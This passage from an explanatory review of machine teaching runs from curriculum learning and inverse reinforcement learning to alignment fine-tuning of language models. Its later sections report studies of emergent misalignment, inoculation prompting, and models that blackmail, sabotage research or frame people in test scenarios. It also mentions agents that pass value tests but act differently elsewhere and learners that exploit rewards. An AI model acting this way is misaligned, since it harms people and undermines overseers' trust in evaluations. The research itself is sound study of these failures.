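This rule tends to produce an easy-to-hard order, even though it doesn't specify one. Early in training, gradients are large and a difficult example can move the learner away from the target, so the difficulty term dominates. Near the target, gradients are small and usefulness matters more. When the teacher chose handwritten digits for a classifier, it started with clear ones and moved on to ambiguous ones.

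If the teacher can invent examples, each example reduces the remaining distance by at least a fixed proportion for many common losses. Making the result a thousand times more accurate therefore takes only about three times as many examples as making it ten times more accurate. A teacher restricted to a pool gets a similar guarantee if it can rescale the items and they cover enough directions. In *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) obtained the same kind of speed-up by choosing inputs at random and synthesising a suitable label for each, so the teacher doesn't have to search a pool.

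The least realistic requirement is that the teacher can see the learner's weights. *Iterative Machine Teaching* also describes a teacher that sees only the learner's outputs, and another that trains a model to imitate those outputs and uses it to pick examples. The imitating teacher sped up digit classification almost as much as the one with full knowledge. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) shows that a teacher that has to query the learner can usually keep the exponential speed-up, even counting the queries. The exception is when the teacher can only rescale examples from a pool and the learner's answers, such as yes or no, don't reveal its underlying score.

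In experiments on linear models, the teacher's sequences also beat ordinary gradient descent on the same selected examples. The paper presents this as evidence that order matters. The result is good evidence that a well-chosen sequence matters, but the teacher could also repeat some examples more than others, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of order.

### The fastest route to a target

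Choosing the best example at each step doesn't always produce the best sequence. In the two-weight example, let the target be $(1,-1)$, which is at a squared distance of 2 from the start. The step-by-step teacher shows example 1 first, reducing this distance to 1.25. Repeating example 1 would reduce it to 1.06, while example 2 would reduce it only to 1.13, so the teacher repeats example 1. Example 2 then reduces it to 0.78. A teacher that planned all three steps could have shown examples 1, 2, 1 and reached 0.70, even though this order is worse after two steps.

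Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, treat choosing a whole sequence of training examples as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics used to steer rockets and robots. The model's weights are the state of the system, and each example is an input that changes it. The aim is to move the weights from their starting values to the target values in as few steps as possible.

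Their learner is a least-squares model trained by gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. The teacher can use any input vector of length up to 1 and any label between −1 and 1. They compared the shortest sequences they could compute with those of the step-by-step teacher from *Iterative Machine Teaching*, which they call the greedy teacher. The target was $(1,0)$ in every case.

| Starting weights | Steps with optimal control | Steps with greedy teacher |
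|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 151 | 219 |
| (0, 2.5) | 153 | 241 |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 259 | 310 |

They studied the structure of the best sequences using Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from the 1950s about the fastest way to steer a system. The principle tracks how much the remaining teaching time would change if each weight changed slightly. On a fastest path, the teacher always picks the example whose step most reduces the remaining time, as calculated from these sensitivities, and every second of teaching cuts that time by exactly one second.

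The greedy teacher follows a similar rule, but it wrongly scores each step by how much it reduces the model's straight-line distance to the target, rather than the time still needed to get there. The correct scores are hard to find because they depend on the rest of the path, so a solver has to work out the scores and the path together. The principle also gives only a necessary condition. Lessard and colleagues found two paths from the same starting point that satisfied it but took different times.

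The best path can look roundabout because the learner moves faster in some directions than in others. Suppose the model has reached $(0.8, 0)$ and the target is $(1,0)$. The model already predicts 0.8 for the example $x=(1,0)$, so even with the largest allowed label, 1, the error is only 0.2 and the step is short. Shrinking the input to $(0.625, 0)$ gives the longest possible step in that direction, about 50% longer. An example with $x=(0,1)$ and $y=1$ has an error of 1 and moves the model sideways more than three times as far as that longest step.

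The greedy teacher quickly brings the model to the horizontal axis, where it seems close to the target, but the model then moves slowly outwards along the axis. The optimal sequence takes a longer path that avoids this slow stretch. In the most extreme task that Lessard and colleagues report, the optimal sequence takes 346 steps, a teacher who heads straight for the target takes 2,849, and the greedy teacher takes 10,581.

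However many weights this learner has, at least one fastest path always stays within a single plane. This makes the problem far easier to solve, but finding a sequence of 2,570 steps still took about five minutes on a laptop. Lessard and colleagues also warn that small numerical errors build up, so a sequence planned in advance will drift unless something corrects it along the way. Developers can't plan alignment data this way because they don't know the target weights. But the greedy teacher's mistake could occur in any training run that picks data by immediate improvement on a test.

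### Easy examples first

Curriculum learning starts with easy examples and gradually adds harder ones. It is a simpler idea and needs no target weights. Animal trainers have long worked this way, and *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) traces the first experiment on it to 1927, when dogs learned to tell visual patterns apart.

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio et al., 2009) formally defines a curriculum for machine learning. Each training example has a weight that sets how often it appears. The weights initially favour easy examples and can only rise. The mix becomes steadily more varied, and training ends on the full dataset with all weights equal.

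"Curriculum Learning" (Bengio et al., 2009) hypothesized that a curriculum works like a *continuation method*, a technique for finding low points in a hilly landscape. The method smooths the landscape until only its broad shape remains, finds the bottom, and then gradually restores the detail while staying at a low point. Easy examples might similarly lead a network into a good valley before harder ones add detail. This hypothesis concerns where training ends up, but a curriculum could also just save time, even in a convex problem where every order leads to the same solution.

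In one experiment, a network learned to recognise rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It did best when it trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles for the first 128 of up to 256 passes, then switched to the more varied shapes. A network trained on both sets mixed together from the start did significantly worse, so the extra examples alone did not explain the gain.

In another experiment, a small language model learned to rank possible next words. It began with text containing only the 5,000 most common words, and the vocabulary grew by 5,000 words on each pass until it reached 20,000. With this curriculum, the average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78, compared with 2.83 without it. If those are natural logarithms, the correct word typically ranked about 16th instead of 17th. The difference was statistically significant but small.

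### When is easy-to-hard ordering justified?

Much depends on what "easy" means. The teacher in the threshold example needed only the two numbers closest to the boundary, which are the hardest to classify. That works for a learner that can switch directly to any rule that fits the examples, but one that adjusts its rule in small steps may do better with clear cases first. Zhu and colleagues mention that the perceptron, an early type of linear classifier, has much better guarantees on how fast it learns when examples far from the boundary come before those near it.

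Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018), in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, separate two meanings of difficulty. One is the loss an example would have under the best possible model. In linear regression, this is the point's distance from the best-fitting line, and they prove that a gradient step on a more distant point makes less progress on average. The other is the example's loss under the current model. Among examples that are equally difficult in the first sense, the model usually learns more from those with higher current loss, provided the steps are small enough.

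The ideal next example is therefore one that the finished model will get right and the current model gets wrong. Such examples are hard to find because a high current loss can mean that the learner has more to learn from an example or that its label is wrong, and the teacher can't tell which from the loss alone. Weinshall and colleagues ranked examples by estimated difficulty, using another network already trained on a different task. Networks trained with this ranking learned faster, especially at the beginning, but their final accuracy improved only sometimes, mainly when the task was hard or the network was small.

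The largest test of these ideas found even less benefit from ordering. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They tried easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orders, each with 180 schedules for how quickly to add more data. Many schedules beat the average result of ordinary training. But the best of 180 results is partly due to chance, so they also ran ordinary training 540 times and used its best results for comparison. No order significantly improved on this fairer baseline.

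Curricula did help in two situations. In one, Wu and colleagues cut training from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, and easy-to-hard ordering beat ordinary training, while hard-to-easy ordering did not. This fits the two-weight example, where order matters most before the learner has settled. But in the shortest runs, gradually enlarging a randomly ordered dataset also helped, so part of the gain came from starting with less data.

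The other situation was noisy data. Easy-to-hard ordering did best by a large margin when between 20% and 80% of the labels were scrambled. But at 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules never reached the mislabelled examples. The benefit there came from leaving out bad data, which a teacher can do without choosing any order.

Later work has tried to separate the effect of order from that of selection. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) compares an easy-to-hard sequence with a constant mix that has the same total amount of each difficulty level. Average scores could be similar, but the easy-to-hard sequence did better on hard items and the constant mix did better on easy ones. An average score can therefore hide an effect of order, which matters if a developer cares most about rare and difficult cases. Reversing the sequence often made the model worse.

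*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) found a similar trade-off in tasks with a simple rule and some exceptions. Both people and networks learned the exceptions better when the rule came first than when the two were mixed. The networks also became slightly worse at cases that followed the rule, but this loss was only about a third the size of the gain on exceptions. The paper attributes the loss to recency, because exceptions made up half of the final training block in the rule-first order and only a quarter in the mixed order. Recency did not explain the gain on exceptions.

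A refusal policy also has a rule and exceptions, so the result might carry over, although the tasks tested were much simpler. The result suggests at least that a developer who puts the exceptions last should check whether the model still follows the rule.

Another reply is that earlier studies measured difficulty badly. *Level Up* (Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) defines difficulty relative to the learner, using a series of increasingly able models to find the problems that separate one level from the next. Training on these problems from easier to harder outperformed the other strategies tested. The approach requires such a series of models for the skill being taught.

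Results for language models conflict. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found that ordering examples by difficulty had no consistent advantage over random order when training models for deductive reasoning, while *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found that pretraining on ordered data worked better than pretraining on the same data shuffled.

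## How do you teach a goal by example?

So far the target has been a rule for labelling cases or a set of weights. A teacher may also want the learner to learn a goal, because an agent with a goal can work out what to do in situations the examples didn't cover.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or *state*. The agent then looks for the *policy*, or way of choosing actions, that collects the most reward over time. In the inverse problem, the learner observes someone's actions, assumes they serve some reward function, and tries to work out which one.

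Most of this work treats reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. For a robot crossing a map, the features $\phi(s)$ might record the type of ground, and the weights $w$ how good or bad each type is. If the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$, the learner infers that no other action $b$ would have been better:

$$w\cdot\left(\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,b)\right)\ \ge\ 0.$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the total amount of each feature the demonstrator will meet after taking $a$ and then acting optimally, with later steps counting for less. Each inequality excludes some weights, so demonstrations shrink the version space, which is the set of goals consistent with the demonstrations so far.

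### One route, many goals

Even knowing how somebody acts in every state doesn't determine the reward function. Doubling all the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, and if every reward is zero, all policies are equally good. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) illustrates the problem with a grid of six cells.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
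| Top | goal | grey | white |
| Bottom | white | white | white |

Each visit to a white cell earns $w_0$ and each visit to the grey cell earns $w_1$. The goal counts as a white cell and ends the journey. Each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. From the top right, a demonstrator can go straight through the grey cell or take the longer way round along the bottom row. If the demonstrator goes round, the longer route must be at least as good:

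$$w_0\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+0.9^4)\ \ge\ w_0+0.9\,w_1+0.9^2\,w_0.$$

This simplifies to $2.539\,w_0 \ge w_1$. The demonstrator also heads for the goal instead of wandering to collect more reward, so $w_0$ can't be positive. If the penalty for a white cell is 1, the penalty for the grey cell must be at least 2.54, but it could be 3 or 300. The difference doesn't affect behaviour in this grid. In a larger grid where the way round took 20 cells, a learner that had settled on 3 would cross the grey cell, while one with 300 would not.

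Where the demonstration starts also matters. From the bottom middle cell, the routes through the grey cell and the white corner are equally long, so a demonstrator who avoids the grey cell shows only that it is no better than a white one. The demonstration from the top right conveys everything the full policy could, because there the demonstrator takes a longer route to avoid the grey cell. Similarly, an assistant's answer that is both kind and honest reveals little about which quality matters more, so a case where the honest answer is unwelcome is more informative.

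### Choosing what to demonstrate

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) gave the first algorithm for choosing such demonstrations. The algorithm measures the learner's uncertainty by the volume of weights that still fit the demonstrations so far. To estimate this volume, it draws random weights and counts how many satisfy all the inequalities so far. It then adds the demonstration that shrinks the volume most, and repeats.

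The algorithm was tested on four navigation tasks. In one, dark ground used ten times as much battery power as light ground, and a single demonstration was enough. The algorithm started that demonstration at a point where a short route over dark ground was only just worse than a long route over light ground. With random starting points, a learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well on two of the tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two. Every demonstration followed the best policy, so the difference came entirely from where the demonstrations started.

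Brown and Niekum found a flaw in this method. If two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both, the learner gets two opposite inequalities, which together make an equation. The weights that satisfy an equation form a flat slice with no volume, so the algorithm stops, even though the slice may contain many different goals.

Their own method avoids volumes:

1. Compute the best policy for the teacher's reward function.
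2. List every inequality that this policy implies, and drop those that follow from the others.
3. For each possible starting point, work out which of the remaining inequalities a demonstration would establish.
4. Keep adding the demonstration that establishes the most inequalities still missing.

This turns teaching into the set cover problem, where the demonstrations must cover inequalities instead of excluding wrong rules. In the six-cell grid, only two inequalities remain after the second step, and the demonstration from the top right covers both.

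Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features. Each demonstration was a single action in a single state.

| Method | Demonstrations | Learner's wrong actions | Time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, with 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| Random | 17.7 | 10.1% | none |

The volume method stopped too early. Set cover used about as many demonstrations as random choice, but the learner made about one-fifteenth as many mistakes. Without the second step, set cover selected 66.7 demonstrations on average, and the learner did hardly any better.

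### Testing a learner's values with a few questions

The same inequalities can be used to test an agent that someone else has trained. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driving test, and counts an agent as aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function. An agent whose rewards are all zero satisfies every inequality above but might still do anything, so the test requires each good action to be strictly better than each bad one.

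One way to check an inequality is to ask the agent which of two routes it prefers. In one of the paper's grids, a robot on an island has to reach a goal without entering the water. A tester can ask whether it would rather go to the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water. Any rational robot that answers both questions correctly is aligned in that grid.

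They also tested a simulated driving task in which the human's values are *implicit*, meaning that the human can compare two manoeuvres but can't write down a reward function. They collected 100 comparisons from a simulated human, estimated the reward function and removed redundant questions. One of the resulting tests used six questions and classified every agent correctly. In a small pilot with real people's comparisons, the test was 72% accurate.

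Another theorem covers infinitely many variations of a task. If the tester can build the test environments and see the agent's whole policy in each, two environments are enough to check alignment in every environment with the same states and rewards.

These results assume a rational agent, meaning one that acts optimally for some reward function. Most also assume this function is a weighted sum of features the human shares. Neither assumption is safe for a language model. The agent must also answer according to the rewards it acts on, so the guarantee fails for a model that gives the expected answers in a test but behaves differently elsewhere. If the tester sees only individual actions, exact verification is impossible even for simple agents, because an agent that chooses partly at random may act differently the next time.

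### Showing and doing

People who know that somebody is learning from them often act differently. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled the difference in three steps. Someone who is simply *doing* a task mostly picks efficient routes. An observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function $R$ from the route $j$. Someone who is *showing* the task picks routes according to how strongly they would lead this observer to the right answer:

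$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R)\ \propto\ P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the teacher favours the most informative routes. Similarly, the examples 2, 18 and 202 teach "even numbers" better than 2, 2 and 2 because they are more informative, although all of them are even.

In one experiment, people crossed a grid of orange, purple and cyan tiles, where each colour was either safe or lost the player two points. Participants who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who knew that another person would learn from their route made detours across several safe colours, and some went back and forth between them. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the tile values better from these teaching routes, even though it did not account for teaching.

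In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) describe a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The human therefore has a reason to inform the robot, even if doing so reduces the immediate reward. In their navigation example, an expert's best route leads the robot to underestimate the reward in part of the map, while a more instructive route visits both places with high reward. They conclude that designers should expect users to depart from expert behaviour.

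### Learners that know they are being taught

As with the refusal rules, a learner that knows its teacher is helpful can also draw conclusions from what the teacher didn't show. Brown and Niekum built a learner that scores each possible reward function by how well it explains the demonstrated actions and by how close the demonstrations are to the set an ideal teacher would have chosen for it. On a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than a standard one.

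Neural networks can't score every possible goal, but they can use a similar idea. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner that sees a small batch of examples and is told which one the teacher picked. The learner adjusts its weights to fit that example and to make the choice look like one a helpful teacher would make. Yuan and colleagues prove that, under convex losses and some further conditions, this learner improves faster than one that only fits the example.

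These gains depend on the teacher choosing examples this way. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) consider a robot that sees a person walk on the pavement and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. A *literal* person, who is not trying to teach, picks a surface at random if both are allowed. A *pedagogic* person would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

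Suppose the robot starts with no opinion on whether the grass is forbidden. If it assumes a literal person, seeing someone on the pavement raises its belief that the grass is forbidden from 1/2 to 2/3. If it assumes a pedagogic person, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. When the person is actually literal and the grass is allowed, a robot that assumes a pedagogic person will reach this false certainty half the time.

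Milli and Dragan prove that the error is worse in this direction whenever the human and robot share a payoff. A robot is literal if it assumes a literal human, and pedagogic if it assumes a pedagogic one. The table ranks the four possible pairs of human and robot, with each pair doing at least as well as the one below it.

| Human | Robot | Why the pair does at least as well as the one below |
|---|---|---|
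| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | This robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human |
| Pedagogic | Literal | A pedagogic human teaches a literal robot at least as well as a literal human does |
| Literal | Literal | This robot is by definition the best response to a literal human |
| Literal | Pedagogic | (lowest payoff) |

A robot that overlooks teaching therefore does at least as well as one that imagines it.

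The result on the coloured-tile data from Ho and colleagues went further than the theorem, because the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of those people fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. But the pedagogic robot still did better in simulations with that mixture, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better didn't help.

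Supervised fine-tuning resembles the literal robot because it doesn't account for why the developer chose the responses. It therefore loses some of the information in a carefully chosen dataset, but it also avoids treating every accidental gap in the data as deliberate.

### How people and language models teach

People who demonstrate a task don't always adapt their demonstration to teach it. In the game in *Show or Tell?* (2020), most people who taught by demonstration played for the highest score, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone. Even their weaker rounds showed no clear teaching strategy. Instructions may help, since Cakmak and Lopes found that people gave more informative demonstrations after reading an explanation of the idea behind the algorithm.

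People also have trouble teaching with rewards and punishments. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, recruited 791 people to train a simulated dog on a row of four tiles with a door at the right end. The dog had to learn to walk towards the door from every tile, but it always started on the tile next to the door. The teacher therefore had to drive the dog away from the door first, using as little reward and punishment as possible, and then teach it to come back.

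An optimal teacher needs 11 steps on average, however much the dog values future rewards and however quickly it learns. People were less efficient and did best with dogs that learned quickly and gave little weight to future rewards, which suggests that they meant each reward as a comment on the last action. A dog that plans ahead can exploit such rewards. In earlier experiments, learners found loops that let them collect praise indefinitely without finishing the task.

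Developers now use language models to write much of their alignment data, so it also matters how models teach. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) had models teach a learner who crosses a network of points to collect rewards but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the learner's route and may reveal one connection. A good teacher infers from the route which connections the learner doesn't know, while a lazy one just reveals a connection between high rewards.

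Most of the models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose connections much like an ideal teacher who infers what the learner doesn't know. Some people did the same, while others relied on simpler rules. When Harootonian and colleagues had teachers first list three connections the learner probably didn't know, people's later teaching improved. The models made sensible lists, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse. The test is encouraging about models as teachers, but its learner is a simple planner missing a few facts. Predicting what a neural network will learn from a document is much harder.

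### Can a teacher aim at values nobody can write down?

The teaching algorithms above take the reward function as an input. One could therefore object that machine teaching can't help with human values, because nobody can write them down as a reward function.

Zhu and colleagues reply that a teacher can recognise the right behaviour without having a formula for it. Their example is someone who can mark the information they want on many web pages but couldn't write a program to extract it. Similarly, someone who can't define honesty may still be able to tell which of two answers is more honest.

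This is a good reply for labelling, since preference pairs need only such judgements, as does a test of the finished model. But being able to recognise good conduct isn't enough to choose which cases to present. Cakmak and Lopes could find the most informative starting point only because they already had the weights. Without them, a teacher has to guess which cases would lead plausible goals to different choices, or do as Brown and colleagues did and collect many judgements before working out which ones matter. Their accuracy fell from 100% with a simulated human to 72% with real people, who may answer inconsistently or care about something missing from the features.

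Inconsistent judgements may not define a target. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function fits all three judgements. The reply also fails when people disagree about what good conduct is, or can't recognise it, for example when a program is too long for anyone to check.

Even a teacher who judges every case correctly may fail if the learner groups cases differently. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, arranged items on a grid so that neighbours usually belonged to the same category. A machine teacher revealed one labelled item per category, and the student had to label the rest. The student sometimes saw the items in a different arrangement from the teacher, so an example that was typical for the teacher could mislead the student. In the study of 480 people, students of a teacher who made no errors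 but saw a very different arrangement did about as well as students of a teacher who mislabelled 40% of the items but saw nearly the same arrangement. A developer choosing alignment data can check whether each example shows good conduct, but can't directly see which other situations the model will treat as similar.

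## Which examples make a language model generalise as intended?

One way to find out which situations a language model treats as similar is to train it on a narrow set of examples and test it on something different. Many rules fit the training examples, and the result shows which one this model learned.

### A thousand good answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs, without preference training or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it what style to respond in. Training a smaller model on sixteen times as much data from the same source didn't improve its answers, but using more varied prompts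 did.

In machine teaching terms, the pretrained learner already ranked "answer helpfully" so high that a small teaching set could select it. But LIMA mostly tested helpfulness on ordinary requests. Values are harder to teach with so few examples, because one response can be consistent with several very different characters.

### The same code with a different lesson

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning models to write code with security flaws also made them misaligned in conversations unrelated to code. Some of their answers promoted anti-human views. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

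Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect with the same data. In their test, each model answers eight open-ended questions 100 times each. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, and any coherent answer below 50 counts as misaligned. The misalignment rate is an average over eight chosen questions, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

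In one control, fine-tuning on similar requests answered with secure code doesn't cause the effect, so training on code alone is not enough to produce it. In another, users ask for insecure code for an educational purpose, and the model still learns to write flawed code but shows much less misalignment.

A simple calculation shows why the request matters. Suppose a learner considers two possible characters for the assistant, one helpful and one malicious, and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the helpful one. The helpful character includes an unrequested security flaw in 1% of responses, and the malicious character does so in 50%. Each unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, so after two of them the odds favour the malicious character by 2.5 to 1. If a teacher has asked for flawed code to show a class, both characters would supply it, so the same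 two responses leave the odds unchanged.

Gradient descent doesn't calculate odds like this, but the example shows how a developer can change what the model learns without changing any of the responses. A reviewer who looked only at the responses would find the two datasets equally bad.

What a model learns also depends on what it already associates with the examples. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and this too produced misaligned answers, while popular tastes did not. The unpopular answers were harmless, so a filter for harmful content would have kept them, but they suggest that these answers still pushed the model towards a malicious character.

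### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues based a training method, *inoculation prompting*, on the effect of context. The developer fine-tunes the model on data with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues' simplest test used mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers also used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. A developer who wanted only the capitals could translate the answers into English or add some English ones. Tan and colleagues instead put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. The resulting GPT-4.1 model almost always replied to new prompts in English, and often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish in ordinary lower case.

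Tan and colleagues think the method works by making the unwanted trait less surprising. When a model gives probability $p$ to the next token in a training response, the gradient pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose the model would begin an answer in Spanish with probability 0.001 without the instruction and 0.99 with it. The instruction then reduces the push towards Spanish about a hundredfold, from 0.999 to 0.01, while the push towards capitals stays the same. Logistic regression likewise learns little from examples it already labels correctly and confidently.

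The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, on cheating at assigned tasks, and on unpopular tastes. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced misaligned answers, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The meaning of the instruction matters, since an instruction that described subtle errors in the code worked, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors gave no protection.

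How well an instruction inoculates a model against a trait depends on the model's earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals.

Inoculated models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions, and some prompts that never appeared in training brought the misalignment back. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capital letters. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. Their method is most useful to a developer who has to train on flawed data, because a developer who writes new data can improve the responses directly.

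### Advice instead of rehearsal

Anthropic had that freedom when it tried to stop its models from misbehaving in invented workplace scenarios. In these tests, a model acting on its own can reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, on several datasets and compared the resulting average misconduct across the three tests.

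| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, filtered for good conduct | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses written under an added instruction about values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The second row is surprising because about 10,000 transcripts of good conduct in very similar scenarios made little difference. One likely reason is that the responses were typical of what the model already produced. It behaved well in 78% of the tests before any of this training, so another transcript of good behaviour added little new information.

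For the third row, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction when generating the responses and removed it before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The responses contained more discussion of ethics, but the decisions were the same as in the second row.

This reverses inoculation, in which Tan and colleagues keep an instruction that explains a bad response so that the model has less reason to change its default behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues remove the instruction that explains a good response, so the model has to change its default behaviour to fit the response. They report a larger reduction in misconduct from a variant that makes the good responses even more surprising, by putting an instruction to "stop at nothing" before highly aligned responses during training.

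The advice dataset in the last row is much less like the tests. A user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, and the model only has to give advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to shut down more of the network without human approval. The response doesn't give a threshold. It recommends finding out why an earlier automated action caused a blackout, and allowing fast action only where the effects are easy to reverse.

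This dataset did as well on the tests as the largest set of similar scenarios, with one twenty-eighth of the data. It also had the best score for overall misaligned behaviour in a separate automated audit. Released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Claude Opus 4.5, on scenarios like the tests. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differed in other ways.

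Training examples that resemble the test leave at least two rules in the version space: behave well in general, and behave well in scenes like the one in the test. Both rules predict a good score, so a good score doesn't show which one the model learned. A good score after training on advice is more informative, because a model that had learned only to give sensible advice could still have blackmailed the engineer in the test.

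### Do the reasons matter?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model to explain why one choice is better than another works better than showing it the right choice. They have strong evidence that the content of the responses matters. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude reread each response alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the response to fit better. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2%.

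The result also suggests that the advice format alone doesn't explain the advice dataset's success, since the unrevised responses had the same format without the same success. But the revision could have corrected bad advice as well as adding reasons, and the instruction about values could have changed the tone and length of the responses. An experiment that kept every recommendation and deleted only the explanations would better isolate the effect of the reasons.

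In theory, including reasons in the examples can help a model generalise as intended. An action alone fits any rule that recommends it, including "refuse whenever the scene looks like a test". An explanation that mentions the engineer's privacy and the company's right to replace its software makes many of those rules less likely. For a language model, the explanation is also part of the response, so training directly raises the probability of reasoning that could apply in other situations. The stated reason may still not be what causes the model to act.

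### Documents about how an AI behaves

Developers can also describe the conduct they want in documents and train a model on them as ordinary text. Kutasov and colleagues tried this to change the expectations about AIs that Claude had learned in pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that those expectations mattered.

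Researchers midtrained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, then trained it on general conversations. Misconduct fell significantly, even though the stories didn't involve blackmail or situations like those in the tests. A larger mix of stories and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the documents approached 350 million tokens, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

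That is over a hundred times as many tokens as the advice dataset used, though the two experiments began with different models. The difference fits Zhou and colleagues' view that a few examples can be enough to select behaviour a model already knows. The constitution, however, contained new information. When Kutasov and colleagues turned the same documents into questions and answers, the model recalled the constitution less accurately and invented more details. On open-ended questions about its values, the documents had only a slight advantage.

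Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, report a much larger advantage for documents. They trained one copy of an open model with 8 billion parameters on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as a normal part of good decision-making, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On 26 questions about animal welfare, the first copy scored 77% and the second 40%.

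The comparison isn't a fair test of format. The documents supplied 5.12 million tokens for the model to learn from, and the answers only 0.19 million. The same Google model wrote the documents and graded the test, so it may have favoured phrases like its own. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge the difference in tokens and note that nobody has checked the grader against human judges.

The advantage also faded with further fine-tuning on unrelated examples. The scores were 47.9% and 41.7% after 2,500 examples, and 52.2% and 51.7% after 5,000. The gap closed partly because the model trained on answers improved, even though the new data weren't about animals. General practice in following instructions raises scores on this test, so the test is an imperfect measure of values.

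In the same study, documents that said AI assistants develop empathy for animals had a larger effect than similar documents that didn't mention AI. The value seems to transfer better when the text connects it to the character the model will play. Training on documents about animals also made the model more compassionate towards humans than training on documents about urban density, and this difference remained after further fine-tuning.

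### When the effect fades

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) gives the clearest negative result. Korbak and colleagues trained three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well in difficult situations, the second on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither. Each set contained about 340 million tokens and came from earlier work by Tice and colleagues, who had found that such documents shift a model towards the behaviour they describe. All three versions then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

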